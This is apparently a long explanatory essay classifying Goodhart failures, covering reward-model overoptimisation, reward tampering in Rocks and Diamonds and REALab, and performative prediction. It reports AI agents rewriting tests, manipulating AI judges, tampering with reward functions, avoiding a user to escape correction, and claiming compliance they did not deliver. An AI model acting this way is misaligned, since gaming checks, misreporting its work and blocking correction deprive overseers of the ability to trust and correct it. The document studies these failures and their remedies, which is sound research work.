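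Manheim had also tried to divide the adversarial type. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* replaces it with five kinds of multi-agent failure, but these seem to overlap too. A commenter on another of Manheim's posts, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, thought that two of the five, feeding an agent false evidence and taking over its goal, looked like special cases of a third, adversarial misalignment. Manheim agreed that there were many connections to existing research and did not dispute the overlap.

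### Where does regressional failure end and extremal failure begin?

Even when two measures are closely correlated, whatever ranks highest on one usually does not rank highest on the other. People call this "tails come apart". Suppose the district tests 1,000 programmes, and ability and score are both normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The top score and the highest ability will each be about 3.2 on average, but the programme with the top score will have an expected ability of about 2.6.

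*Goodhart Taxonomy* counts this as regressional. A commenter said they would have called it extremal, and asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant said it was not, although the two cannot be completely separated because the regressional effect is always present. In the example with the circle, the options that score highest on the proxy would differ from the best options even without the circle. Adding the circle makes strong optimisation work against the goal rather than just miss the best option.

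This explains the example well, but harm does not reliably distinguish the types. Heavy-tailed noise and the clerk's typing errors can also make optimisation work against the goal, even when there is no boundary like the circle.

Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of one's data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). On this view, the type depends on what the regulator has observed. In the earlier example of a curve that flattens out, the district suffered an extremal failure at 95 because it had mostly seen scores between 40 and 70. A neighbouring district with plenty of data up to 100 can fit the curve correctly and will have only regressional errors at 95, even if its test and pupils are identical.

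That distinction is useful to a regulator, which needs to know when it is moving into unfamiliar conditions. But it means nobody can label a case from a description of the metric and the goal alone.

Manheim and Garrabrant also group the remedies differently. Garrabrant gave different advice for regressional and extremal cases, but in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim expects similar strategies to work for both, such as limiting optimisation, letting people correct the metric, and checking results externally before moving into new territory. Manheim thinks caution is less effective against causal failures. For example, someone might get rid of birds that eat crops without realising that the birds also eat other pests. If the experts who review the plan share this mistaken model, they will approve it.

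### Answer length as a test case

An experiment with language models shows how the regressional, extremal and causal labels can all end up near the same feature. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models, which score a system's answers, to imitate a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. They then optimised answers for the imitations' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

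d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers had moved from the system's usual ones. They linked α to regressional failure and β mostly to extremal failure.

Under these labels, one remedy would reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure. The remedy is to repeatedly collect fresh human feedback and train a new reward model. For reinforcement learning, where the formula is slightly different, the paper calculates that k rounds of this would, under some simplifying assumptions, raise the final gold score by βd log k but would not change the part that depends on α.

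The causal type is less clearly distinct from the others. Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps, which is extremal failure. If length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, optimisation may produce longer answers that are no better, which they called causal failure. They described causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, treating noise as one example of a feature that correlates with the score without causing quality. They expected the two types to behave similarly in their experiments.

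Garrabrant's test for causal failures gives a different answer for one of their two methods, generating n answers and keeping one. Suppose that an answer's length and quality each equal its informativeness plus an independent factor, and that informativeness and both factors have a variance of 1. An existing answer that is 2 units longer than average is then, on average, 1 unit better. Choosing long answers therefore helps, but padding an answer with 2 units of extra text does not. Generating n answers and keeping one is only selection, so overlooking a shared cause does not make its failure causal. Reinforcement learning fits the causal label better because it changes the system that writes the answers and can teach it to pad them.

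The 2022 experiment was not expected to show adversarial failure, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Newer models can't safely be assumed to be that weak, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists manipulating AI judges and rewriting software tests among its exploits. The paper sorts exploits by where they act, such as on surface features, the evaluator or the wider environment, rather than by the four Goodhart types.

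### Do people apply the labels consistently?

Ben Pace, an early user of the scheme, applied it to treating other people's agreement as a sign that one is right. One of the cases was power, since people tend to agree more with those who have it. Pace first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and was still unsure. It seemed adversarial if others were deliberately deceiving the powerful person, but closer to regressional if they simply gave way without hostility. Pace also found that exaggerating a regressional example could make it extremal, as when the person with some power is instead the dictator of a small country.

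A reader suggested that regressional proxies fail as soon as one optimises them, while extremal ones work until they reach very high values. The reader's example of a regressional proxy was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their tasks until they set up a filter that deletes all incoming email. Under the original definitions this failure is causal, because the filter acts directly on the proxy. Someone who instead looked for people whose inboxes were already empty would probably find people who had done their work. Regressional proxies, by contrast, often keep working under optimisation.

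More recently, researchers have applied the labels to AI agents. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model to detect cheating in recordings of agents doing command-line tasks. Their dataset sorts exploits into 11 categories, and they assign Goodhart types to four of them:

| Exploit category | Goodhart type | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Extremal | The agent satisfies the checker to a pathological degree |
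| Output spoofing | Extremal | None |
| Structural extraction | Adversarial | The agent reads the checker's code to find the expected outputs |
| Constraint loophole | Causal | The agent follows the letter of the specification but not its intent |

These reasons are too brief to settle the classification. Most exploits, whatever their type, follow the letter of a specification but not its intent. Belenky and colleagues also do not say whether the AI agent is the regulator or a separate party, and Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between causal and adversarial failures depends on this. In one of their adversarial examples, Belenky and colleagues treat the training signal as the adversary, although a training signal has no goals.

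Their examples of extremal and causal failure also overlap. In the extremal example, an AI told to maximise test coverage writes trivial tests that run the code without checking its logic. In the causal example, an AI told to add unit tests writes tests that pass without the development work that normally accompanies them. In both cases the AI intervenes to produce evidence of quality without improving the software.

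*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied whether AI assistants follow instructions about how to do a task, such as reading fifty files one at a time. With the default wording, none of six models complied in any of 60 sessions, although at least 90% of the time they said they would. Shin calls this regressional Goodhart, arguing that training rewards are based on the text of a reply and not on what the assistant does.

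This fits only the widest wording of the regressional type, which covers selection for any difference between the proxy and the goal. The errors followed a pattern that a noise model would not predict. Compliance was 97% when assistants had to record the reasons for their decisions, but 4% when they had to mask personal data before analysing it. Removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance on the file-reading task from 0% to about 75%. Gao and colleagues classify a similar problem, a proxy that ignores relevant features, as extremal Goodhart.

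These disagreements come from a handful of cases, so they do not show how often people disagree overall. No published study appears to have measured whether independent raters give the same cases the same Goodhart labels. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposed testing the scheme by sorting existing collections of examples into it, and Belenky and colleagues leave the labelling of individual recordings to future work. Shin measured agreement among nine human raters, but they were judging whether assistants had followed instructions, not the type of failure.

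*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a test of rater agreement on research claims, and a similar test would be useful for Goodhart failures. Seven language models classified the same 186 claims using the same codebook and worked examples. The researchers decided in advance to require a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models reached 0.66 for the methods behind the claims but only 0.56 for the claims' wording. A codebook for Goodhart failures would have to specify who the regulator is in each case, what data it had before it started optimising, and whether it selected or intervened. Without those facts, careful raters could disagree about a case even if they understood the four definitions the same way.

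## Is tampering with the measurement a form of causal Goodhart?

Tampering means changing the instrument, record or rule that produces a score, instead of changing what the score measures. For example, a tutoring company that cannot improve its pupils' reading might get into the district's database and add five points to their scores. AI researchers study tampering because a system trained to earn rewards may find it easier to change how its rewards are calculated than to do its task.

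The original four types already cover tampering as a form of causal Goodhart. That label describes the mechanism well, but the usual advice for avoiding causal failures does little to prevent tampering.

### The argument for reduction

Metric manipulation, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal subtypes, covers the teacher who changes grades. Changing a few grades makes them a less useful measure of learning, and changing all of them makes them useless. This happens however learning and grades were connected before, because the new grades depend only on what the teacher enters.

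Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, AI safety researchers at DeepMind, reached the same classification by another route in 2019. They compared the Goodhart types with a scheme that sorts safety problems by where a designer's wishes get lost on the way to a working system:

| Where the gap opens | Typical problem | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Between what the designer wants and the best approximation the chosen formalism allows | The formalism is too crude | Regressional |
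| Between that approximation and the objective the designer states | The system exploits a loophole or causes side effects | Extremal |
| Between the stated objective and the code that runs | The system tampers with its reward | Causal |

They draw tampering as U* → U ← W, where U* is the goal (G) and U is the proxy (M). W is something else that affects the proxy, such as a reward function's parameters, people's feedback or a sensor's settings. An agent that changes W can raise the proxy without affecting the goal.

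Suppose M = G + W, where G is a programme's reading ability and W is ordinary clerical error. G and W are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If someone takes an average programme and raises W by 5, its score goes from 0 to 5 and its reading ability stays at 0. If the district instead searched untouched records until it found a programme that scored 5, the expected ability would be 4, and the one-point gap would be regressional. By Garrabrant's sampling test, the failure from tampering is causal.

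How much this harms the score as a measure depends on which programmes get the extra points. If every programme gets them, the correlation between M and G stays at 0.89, but anyone who interprets the new scores like the old ones will overestimate ability by 4. If a random half of the programmes get them, the correlation falls to 0.37.

The sampling test also assumes that nobody has tampered with the records beforehand. Suppose one programme in a thousand already has five points added. Then about 96% of the programmes scoring 5 have altered records, and the expected ability at that score is only 0.17. The district has only selected programmes, so sampling no longer prevents the failure, even though the people who altered the records did intervene. Developers who train many versions of an AI system and keep the highest-scoring one are in a similar position if some versions have learned to tamper.

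### Rocks and diamonds

Krakovna and Kumar's example is Rocks and Diamonds, a small simulated grid in which an agent pushes objects towards a goal area. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it in detail. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent actually receives

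observed reward = a × diamonds + b × rocks,

where a and b are each either +1 or −1. The two values belong to two tiles in the grid, and the agent can flip either value by standing on its tile. At the start they are the wrong way round, with a = −1 and b = +1, so the agent earns rewards for rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects both values.

In a version with one diamond and two rocks, an agent that accepts the correction and delivers only the diamond gets an observed reward of 1, which is also the intended reward. It can raise its observed reward to 3 by making both values +1 and delivering everything, but the intended reward is then 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard reinforcement learning agent would do this. In Krakovna and Kumar's diagram, a and b together are W.

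The agent can also tamper by avoiding the user. It then keeps the faulty reward function and delivers the two rocks, which gives an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of −2. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the designers were relying on the agent to pass the user and receive the correction.

This fits metric manipulation less neatly, since the agent has prevented someone else from setting W rather than setting anything itself. The failure is still causal in a broad sense, because the agent's choice of route determines what W will be, but the 2018 paper does not model a regulator that blocks a correction to its own metric.

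### Who counts as the regulator?

In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher's altering of grades as causal or adversarial depending on whether the teacher is the regulator. With AI, the classification depends on whether the developers and their system count as one optimiser or two. Krakovna and Kumar treat the agent as whatever maximises U, which makes tampering causal. One could equally say that the agent has its own goal, the reward, and that the developers are the regulator. Tampering is then adversarial, a limiting case of the cobra effect in which the agent's only goal is the regulator's metric. The mechanism is metric manipulation in both cases.

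Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where the adversarial type belonged in their mapping. They thought adversarial failures could occur at any of the three gaps, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U* and U. In a later review, one of them recalled first grouping the adversarial type with problems like tampering and then deciding this was wrong, but still endorsed the mapping as a whole. Krakovna and Kumar also doubted their boundary between regressional and extremal failures, since a badly chosen formalism could be wrong in systematic ways that produce extremal failures.

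Neither doubt counts against calling tampering causal, because the adversarial label can apply alongside the causal one.

### Gaming a rule or changing it

The 2018 notation gives a stronger reason to resist the reduction. It defines M as a fixed function of the state, so nobody can change a programme's score without changing the programme's state. Metric manipulation instead treats M as a quantity that the regulator can set directly. One can reconcile the two by enlarging the state to include the database, or by accepting that the tamperer has replaced M with a different function.

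Everitt and colleagues distinguish gaming a reward function from tampering with it by writing the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ stands for the function's parameters. An agent games the function by finding a state S that the function overvalues, and tampers with it by changing Θ.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case of gaming. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. It had not interfered with the reward function, and the researchers could have prevented this with a better one, such as one that also required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* makes the same distinction between gaming and tampering, and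 notes that some people use "reward hacking" for both.

However, the line depends on how one interprets the environment. Everitt and colleagues point out that one cannot identify tampering with the reward function in a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The two tiles in Rocks and Diamonds are ordinary parts of the grid until someone specifies that they hold the reward function. A model that includes the tiles in the state predicts every reward correctly, but it does not specify that flipping a tile is tampering and pushing a diamond is not.

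An agent can also tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In another version of the diamond grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function still counts the diamonds in view. Whether this tampering replaces M, as the objection claims, depends on which input M is defined to take. M has not changed if its input is the camera image, but it has if its input is the actual positions of the diamonds.

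Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this case. They say reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describe tampering with the input as a specific kind of gaming. Manheim similarly lists "input spoofing and filtering" separately from "goal co-option or direct hacking" among multi-agent failures.

Whether an agent has tampered with the input also depends on what the designers intended. A robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns its head, which is not a problem. Everitt and colleagues call a change tampering only if the agent alters the relationship between the world and the observation beyond the range the designers intended.

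Borderline cases are easy to find. A simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues present this as a result of inaccurate human feedback and discuss reward tampering separately. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it might be tampering with the input. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints. A flawed reward usually has to be redefined, while a badly constrained environment needs bug fixes or explicit limits. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

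### Making work harder to evaluate

A company could also weaken the district's evaluation by submitting lesson records so long and complicated that the district's reviewers can check only a small part of them. The reviewers would still use the same form and standards, and the company would not have altered a score, a rule or a camera, but a high rating would be weaker evidence that the lessons were good.

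In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026), Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang distinguish a Goodhart regime, in which the agent games a fixed evaluation, from a Campbell regime, in which the agent weakens the evaluation itself. They specify that the agent does this by producing work that is harder to assess, not by modifying the evaluator's code. Strictly speaking, an agent that flips the tiles in Rocks and Diamonds therefore belongs to neither regime.

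The two regimes are definitions, but Wang and Huang only conjecture that agents pass from one to the other at some threshold of capability. They reason that an agent with few resources gains most by using them on its work. As its resources grow, extra work brings smaller gains, until the agent gains more by using some of them to weaken the evaluation. This argument is only partial. A full proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation changes in only one direction as capability grows, which they have not verified in general. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent may leave its designers worse off.

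Wang and Huang use Goodhart's name only for failures under a fixed evaluation, which excludes tampering by definition. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is broader because it does not require the evaluation to stay fixed. The case of the company with the unreadable records meets their definition, because the company intervened on something that connects the quality of its lessons to its rating.

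*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey, sorts failures by the part of the system that the AI exploits:

| Class | What the AI exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Superficial traits that go with high scores | Padding an answer |
| Representation | Shortcuts that look the same as real work | Inventing the reasoning behind an answer |
| Evaluator | The model or judge that assigns the score | Manipulating an AI judge |
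| Environment | Tools, logs, tests and sensors | Rewriting a test |

The survey puts reward tampering in the environment class, along with tricks that depend on the camera angle. Everitt and colleagues thought the agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously, but AI agents have since interfered with the tests meant to check their work.

These classes identify which part of the system a developer should defend, but not how the proxy diverged from the goal. Padding belongs to the feature class whether the failure is extremal or causal. Manipulating a judge and rewriting a test belong to different classes, although Krakovna and Kumar's diagram could represent either as a change to W. The survey's environment class is therefore compatible with treating tampering as causal.

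### Can the regulator repair the score afterwards?

When an agent games a reward function, the designers can improve the function. If it was learned from human judgements, Krakovna and colleagues suggest collecting more feedback to correct the errors that the agent exploited. Tampering makes this correction harder, because the new feedback may come through the same corrupted channel.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) model the problem by separating the feedback a supervisor sends from the feedback the agent observes. A corruption function, which depends on the state of the world, turns the first into the second. They assume that the supervisor's feedback is accurate, so in their model even a perfect proxy can fail. A hardware fault can also corrupt the feedback, but that is not a Goodhart effect because optimisation did not cause it.

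In their simulated environment, the reward is the distance between two blocks, both of which the agent can push. For each new reward, the system places one block relative to the original position of the other, the reference block, but measures the distance from the reference block's current position. Pushing the first block therefore causes an error that lasts only until the next reward, while pushing the reference block causes a permanent one. For example, if the true reward is 2 and the agent moves the reference block three units further away, the reward reads as 5, and every later reward is also 3 too high.

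Even this permanent error leaves information in the score. It adds 3 to every reward, so a true reward of 4 reads as 7. Better behaviour still earns more, and anyone who knew about the shift could subtract it. The information disappears only if the agent fixes the reading at one value regardless of how it behaves. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of metric manipulation already describes that outcome, because setting M to a fixed value destroys its relationship with G. The loss of information is therefore a poor reason for treating tampering as a new type.

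The 2018 functions have no time index, so they represent tampering in the same way however long the damage lasts. If a teacher alters this term's grades, next term's exam is still intact, and the school can find out what the pupils know by testing them again. But a teacher who alters the marking software spoils the results of every exam until someone notices.

More data does not necessarily help either. Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with a noisy reward, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explains that corruption is a harder problem because the observed reward may be biased. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a typical error of 0.1, but if someone has added 5 to every reading, the average will still be about 5 too high.

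An agent may tamper with its reward in the future even if its past rewards were accurate. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward whenever the world is as they want it. The agent may conclude that its goal is to bring about that state of the world, or that it is to have the reward sent. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, and no observation can refute the second, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward.

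### Remedies that protect the channel

Garrabrant suggested two ways to avoid causal failures. One is to choose among existing options instead of intervening. The other is to work out the causal structure and check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. The second assumes that whoever intervenes wants the goal but might be mistaken about how to reach it. A teacher who inflates grades already knows that this teaches students nothing. A more accurate causal model would only help a reward-seeking agent find better ways to tamper.

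Everitt and colleagues instead try to remove the agent's reason for tampering. In one of their designs, the agent judges all future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing directly by installing a more generous function for later. The result depends on whether the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its own later behaviour. In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, the designs lead to these outcomes, measured by the rewards from the functions in place at the end:

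| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both values +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes in its later behaviour | Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function and ignores such changes | Accepts the correction and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the second row predicts that after a correction it would start collecting diamonds, which its current reward function penalises, so it avoids the user. The agent in the third row plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid the correction. The second design may be better when the main danger is accidental damage to a good reward function, while the third may be better when users need to be able to change a bad one.

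One condition of the guarantee for the third design is that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties could inspect the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent was inclined to cooperate.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change how the agent collects feedback by combining a supervisor's approval with decoupled feedback, which is feedback on hypothetical actions. They find that this gives the agent the right incentives both during and at the end of learning, for a natural class of corruption functions.

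Different kinds of tampering need different protection. A reward function with access to the agent's full history could in principle give no reward to an agent that had covered its camera lens with pictures of diamonds. But this would not protect against an agent that had replaced the reward function itself, because the original function would no longer determine the reward.

None of these methods produces a better proxy. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open how to specify a good reward function. An agent that never tampers could still turn the Lego block upside down, and a perfect rule for stacking blocks would not stop an agent from overwriting the rule.

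The causal label does help designers build such protection. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of its reward only if that thing lies on a causal path from its decisions to the reward. Their methods remove the reward function, or the information it receives, from the paths that the agent optimises. Krakovna and Kumar similarly describe the remedies for tampering as changes to the causal graph. The designer still has to specify which parts of the graph belong to the measuring system, because the agent also needs a causal path to the reward to do its task.

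## Is it a new type when measuring or predicting people changes them?

Tampering with a score changes only the record, but an honest forecast can change what it describes, because people may act on it. If a navigation app recommends a side road as the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may follow the advice to block the road. If a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an action instead of describing one, as when someone says "I promise".

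Most cases where measuring or predicting people changes them are causal or adversarial Goodhart. The hard case is a forecast that makes things worse but remains accurate. It fits none of the four types, but it may not be a Goodhart effect either.

### Predictions that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced this with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

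PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that results from using it. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using this one. In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken stable models to echo chambers, because the available data never count against them, even if another model would have done better had it been used.

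For example, suppose a school district publishes a yearly forecast, θ, of how many days the average pupil will miss. Families take the forecast as a sign of what is normal, so the average absence turns out to be 10 + 0.5θ days. A statistician starts with a forecast of 0 and each year replaces it with the previous year's result:

| Year | Forecast | Actual absence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
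| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A forecast of 20 days is stable because it leads to 20 days of absence. If families had ignored the forecasts, absence would have stayed at 10 days.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is 0.5 here, so the distance halves every year. If absence were 10 + 1.5θ instead, the forecasts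 would go from 0 to 10, 25 and 47.5, and keep growing.

There may also be no stable forecast. Suppose the district sends out attendance officers whenever the forecast is 15 days or more, and the officers cut absence from 20 days to 10. A forecast of 10 then leads to 20 days of absence, a forecast of 20 leads to 10, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. Such cutoffs are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that Wisconsin public schools step in to help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

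Farina and Perdomo proved that a mixture of models can still reach stability, however people respond. Their result covers any "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the attendance example, a statistician who averaged all past years instead of copying the latest one would end up with forecasts very close to 15, some just below the cutoff and some at or above it. Absence would be 20 days in about half the years and 10 in the rest, and no single forecast would have had a noticeably lower squared error over those years.

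The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because publishing them would change the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same limits. Under those conditions, a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

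### Windmills, bookshelves and tax cuts

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrated causal Goodhart with windmills that slow the wind they were built to catch. This is a performative case that involves no people. The crowded side road has the same structure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* uses the causal label only for cases where the regulator's own action changes the causal structure, and both examples fit that description.

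Kehrenberg and colleagues object to treating performative prediction as a repackaging of Goodhart's law, pointing out that drivers can make a forecast wrong without trying to manipulate anything. This is a good reply to people who think Goodhart's law is only about gaming, but it does not show that the four types are incomplete, because causal Goodhart does not require anyone to game the metric.

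Other cases do involve gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which presents gaming as a consequence of Goodhart's law, models it as a game in which one side publishes a classifier and the people it will classify then respond. Perdomo and colleagues showed that such games are a special case of performative prediction, where D(θ) describes the population after everyone has changed their features in whatever way benefits them most. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, such gaming is usually a cobra effect.

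Charles Goodhart also studied this problem with Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which considers people who can manipulate the inputs to a published prediction formula at a known cost. Suppose a selective school predicts how well applicants will do and adds 2 points for each shelf of books at home. Buying books for show costs a family the equivalent of 2a² points, where a is the number of shelves. The family does best by buying half a shelf, which raises the prediction by 1 point at a cost of 0.5 points.

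If the school knows these costs, it can subtract 1 point from everyone, which makes the predictions as accurate as before. But the families cannot stop buying books, because any family that did would fall a point behind. Each family spends 0.5 points' worth of money and gains nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, and the harm remains after the school has repaired its metric.

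But if the children read the books, their results may improve. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which makes the outcome better. A prediction can therefore change people without anything going wrong.

Economists call the same problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticised economists for using relationships estimated from past data to simulate new policies. Those relationships depend on people's decisions, and a new policy can change those decisions by changing what people expect.

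One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose people spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income, and half of the variation in incomes is lasting and half is temporary. An extra dollar of income then goes with 45 cents of extra spending on average. If a new tax policy makes every change in income a lasting one, and people know it, the figure becomes 90 cents. The original estimate could have been exactly right for the old policy. Lucas stressed that his argument rests on a difference between the true structures before and after the change, not on errors in estimating either. More elaborate models of change over time are not enough to avoid the problem, because Lucas was already criticising models of that kind, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

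This case closely resembles the windmill example. The causal label explains it better than the adversarial one because it identifies what broke the relationship. One could call the case adversarial because the households have their own goals, but they are not trying to exploit the government's estimate.

### When the forecast stays accurate

The attendance forecast is harder to fit into the scheme. The district presumably wants pupils to miss as few days as possible. After several years of model retraining, pupils miss twice as many days as they would have without the forecasts, yet the forecast is exactly right on average. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, and the relationship between forecast and absence has not.

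Publishing forecasts can even strengthen their correlation with actual absence. Suppose the district makes a separate forecast for each school. Underlying absence varies between schools with a standard deviation of 3 days, and chance adds independent variation of the same size. The best private forecasts have a correlation of 0.71 with actual absence. If the district publishes its forecasts and each school's families respond as before, the stable forecast for every school is twice the school's underlying absence, and the correlation rises to 0.89.

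van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, so they die sooner, and the model now separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. In simulations, the researchers found that this could happen without unusually large treatment effects. They did not study a real hospital where it had happened.

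If a school helps every pupil who a model predicts will drop out, and the help works, the predictions will be wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition arguably counts this as a Goodhart effect, because acting on the predictions destroyed their relationship with graduation. So the definition can include a success while excluding the harmful attendance forecast.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result that limits how well such harm can hide. They considered a model that is calibrated on past data, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If the same model is still calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed only treatments that make no difference. The theorem covers a simple setting with two treatment options and two possible outcomes, but similar reasoning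 applies to the attendance forecast. A private forecast of 10 days would have been correct, and publishing it raised absence to 15. That error of 5 days was evidence that the forecast had an effect, and retraining removed it.

### A missing type, or a different kind of failure?

The answer depends on the goal and the metric. If the district only wants to know how many days pupils will miss, the forecast is its metric for absence. Publishing the forecast at first breaks the relationship between the forecast and absence, which is causal Goodhart, and retraining then repairs it. Once the forecast reaches 20, the district has the accurate forecast it wanted.

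If the goal is low absence and the metric is forecast accuracy, the metric never tracks the goal, so there is no relationship that could collapse. For published forecasts between 0 and 20, the error and the number of days missed always add up to 20, so any gain in accuracy comes with an equal rise in absence.

The same loss would be a Goodhart effect if the history were different. Suppose schools with accurate private forecasts used to have lower absence because they knew where to send their attendance officers. If the district then judged schools by accuracy and made them publish their forecasts, it would break the link between accuracy and lower absence. That would be causal Goodhart again and would not need a fifth type.

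The attendance case therefore looks like a failure outside Goodhart's law. It does not fit the popular wording either, since the forecast is still a good measure. The district's mistake was to pursue accuracy when it cared about absence. As Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a loss function can reward either accuracy or a desired outcome. The optimal forecast is 20 if the loss is squared error, but 0 if the loss is days missed. Forecasting 0 keeps absence low, but only because the district publishes a number it knows is wrong by 10 days.

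Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be right on average and still be nearly useless. Suppose parents withdraw their children from a school they expect to close, so that its chance of closing nearly matches the forecast. That chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. A forecaster who switches evenly between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but the school will be about as likely to close as to stay open. The expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could produce in this case. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected squared error of only 0.01, because it makes the outcome almost certain.

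This gives a forecaster two ways to score well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. A forecaster rewarded for low error could score equally well by steering the school towards closing or towards staying open, although the district would care which happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that AI systems might steer, for instance if they search through possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score.

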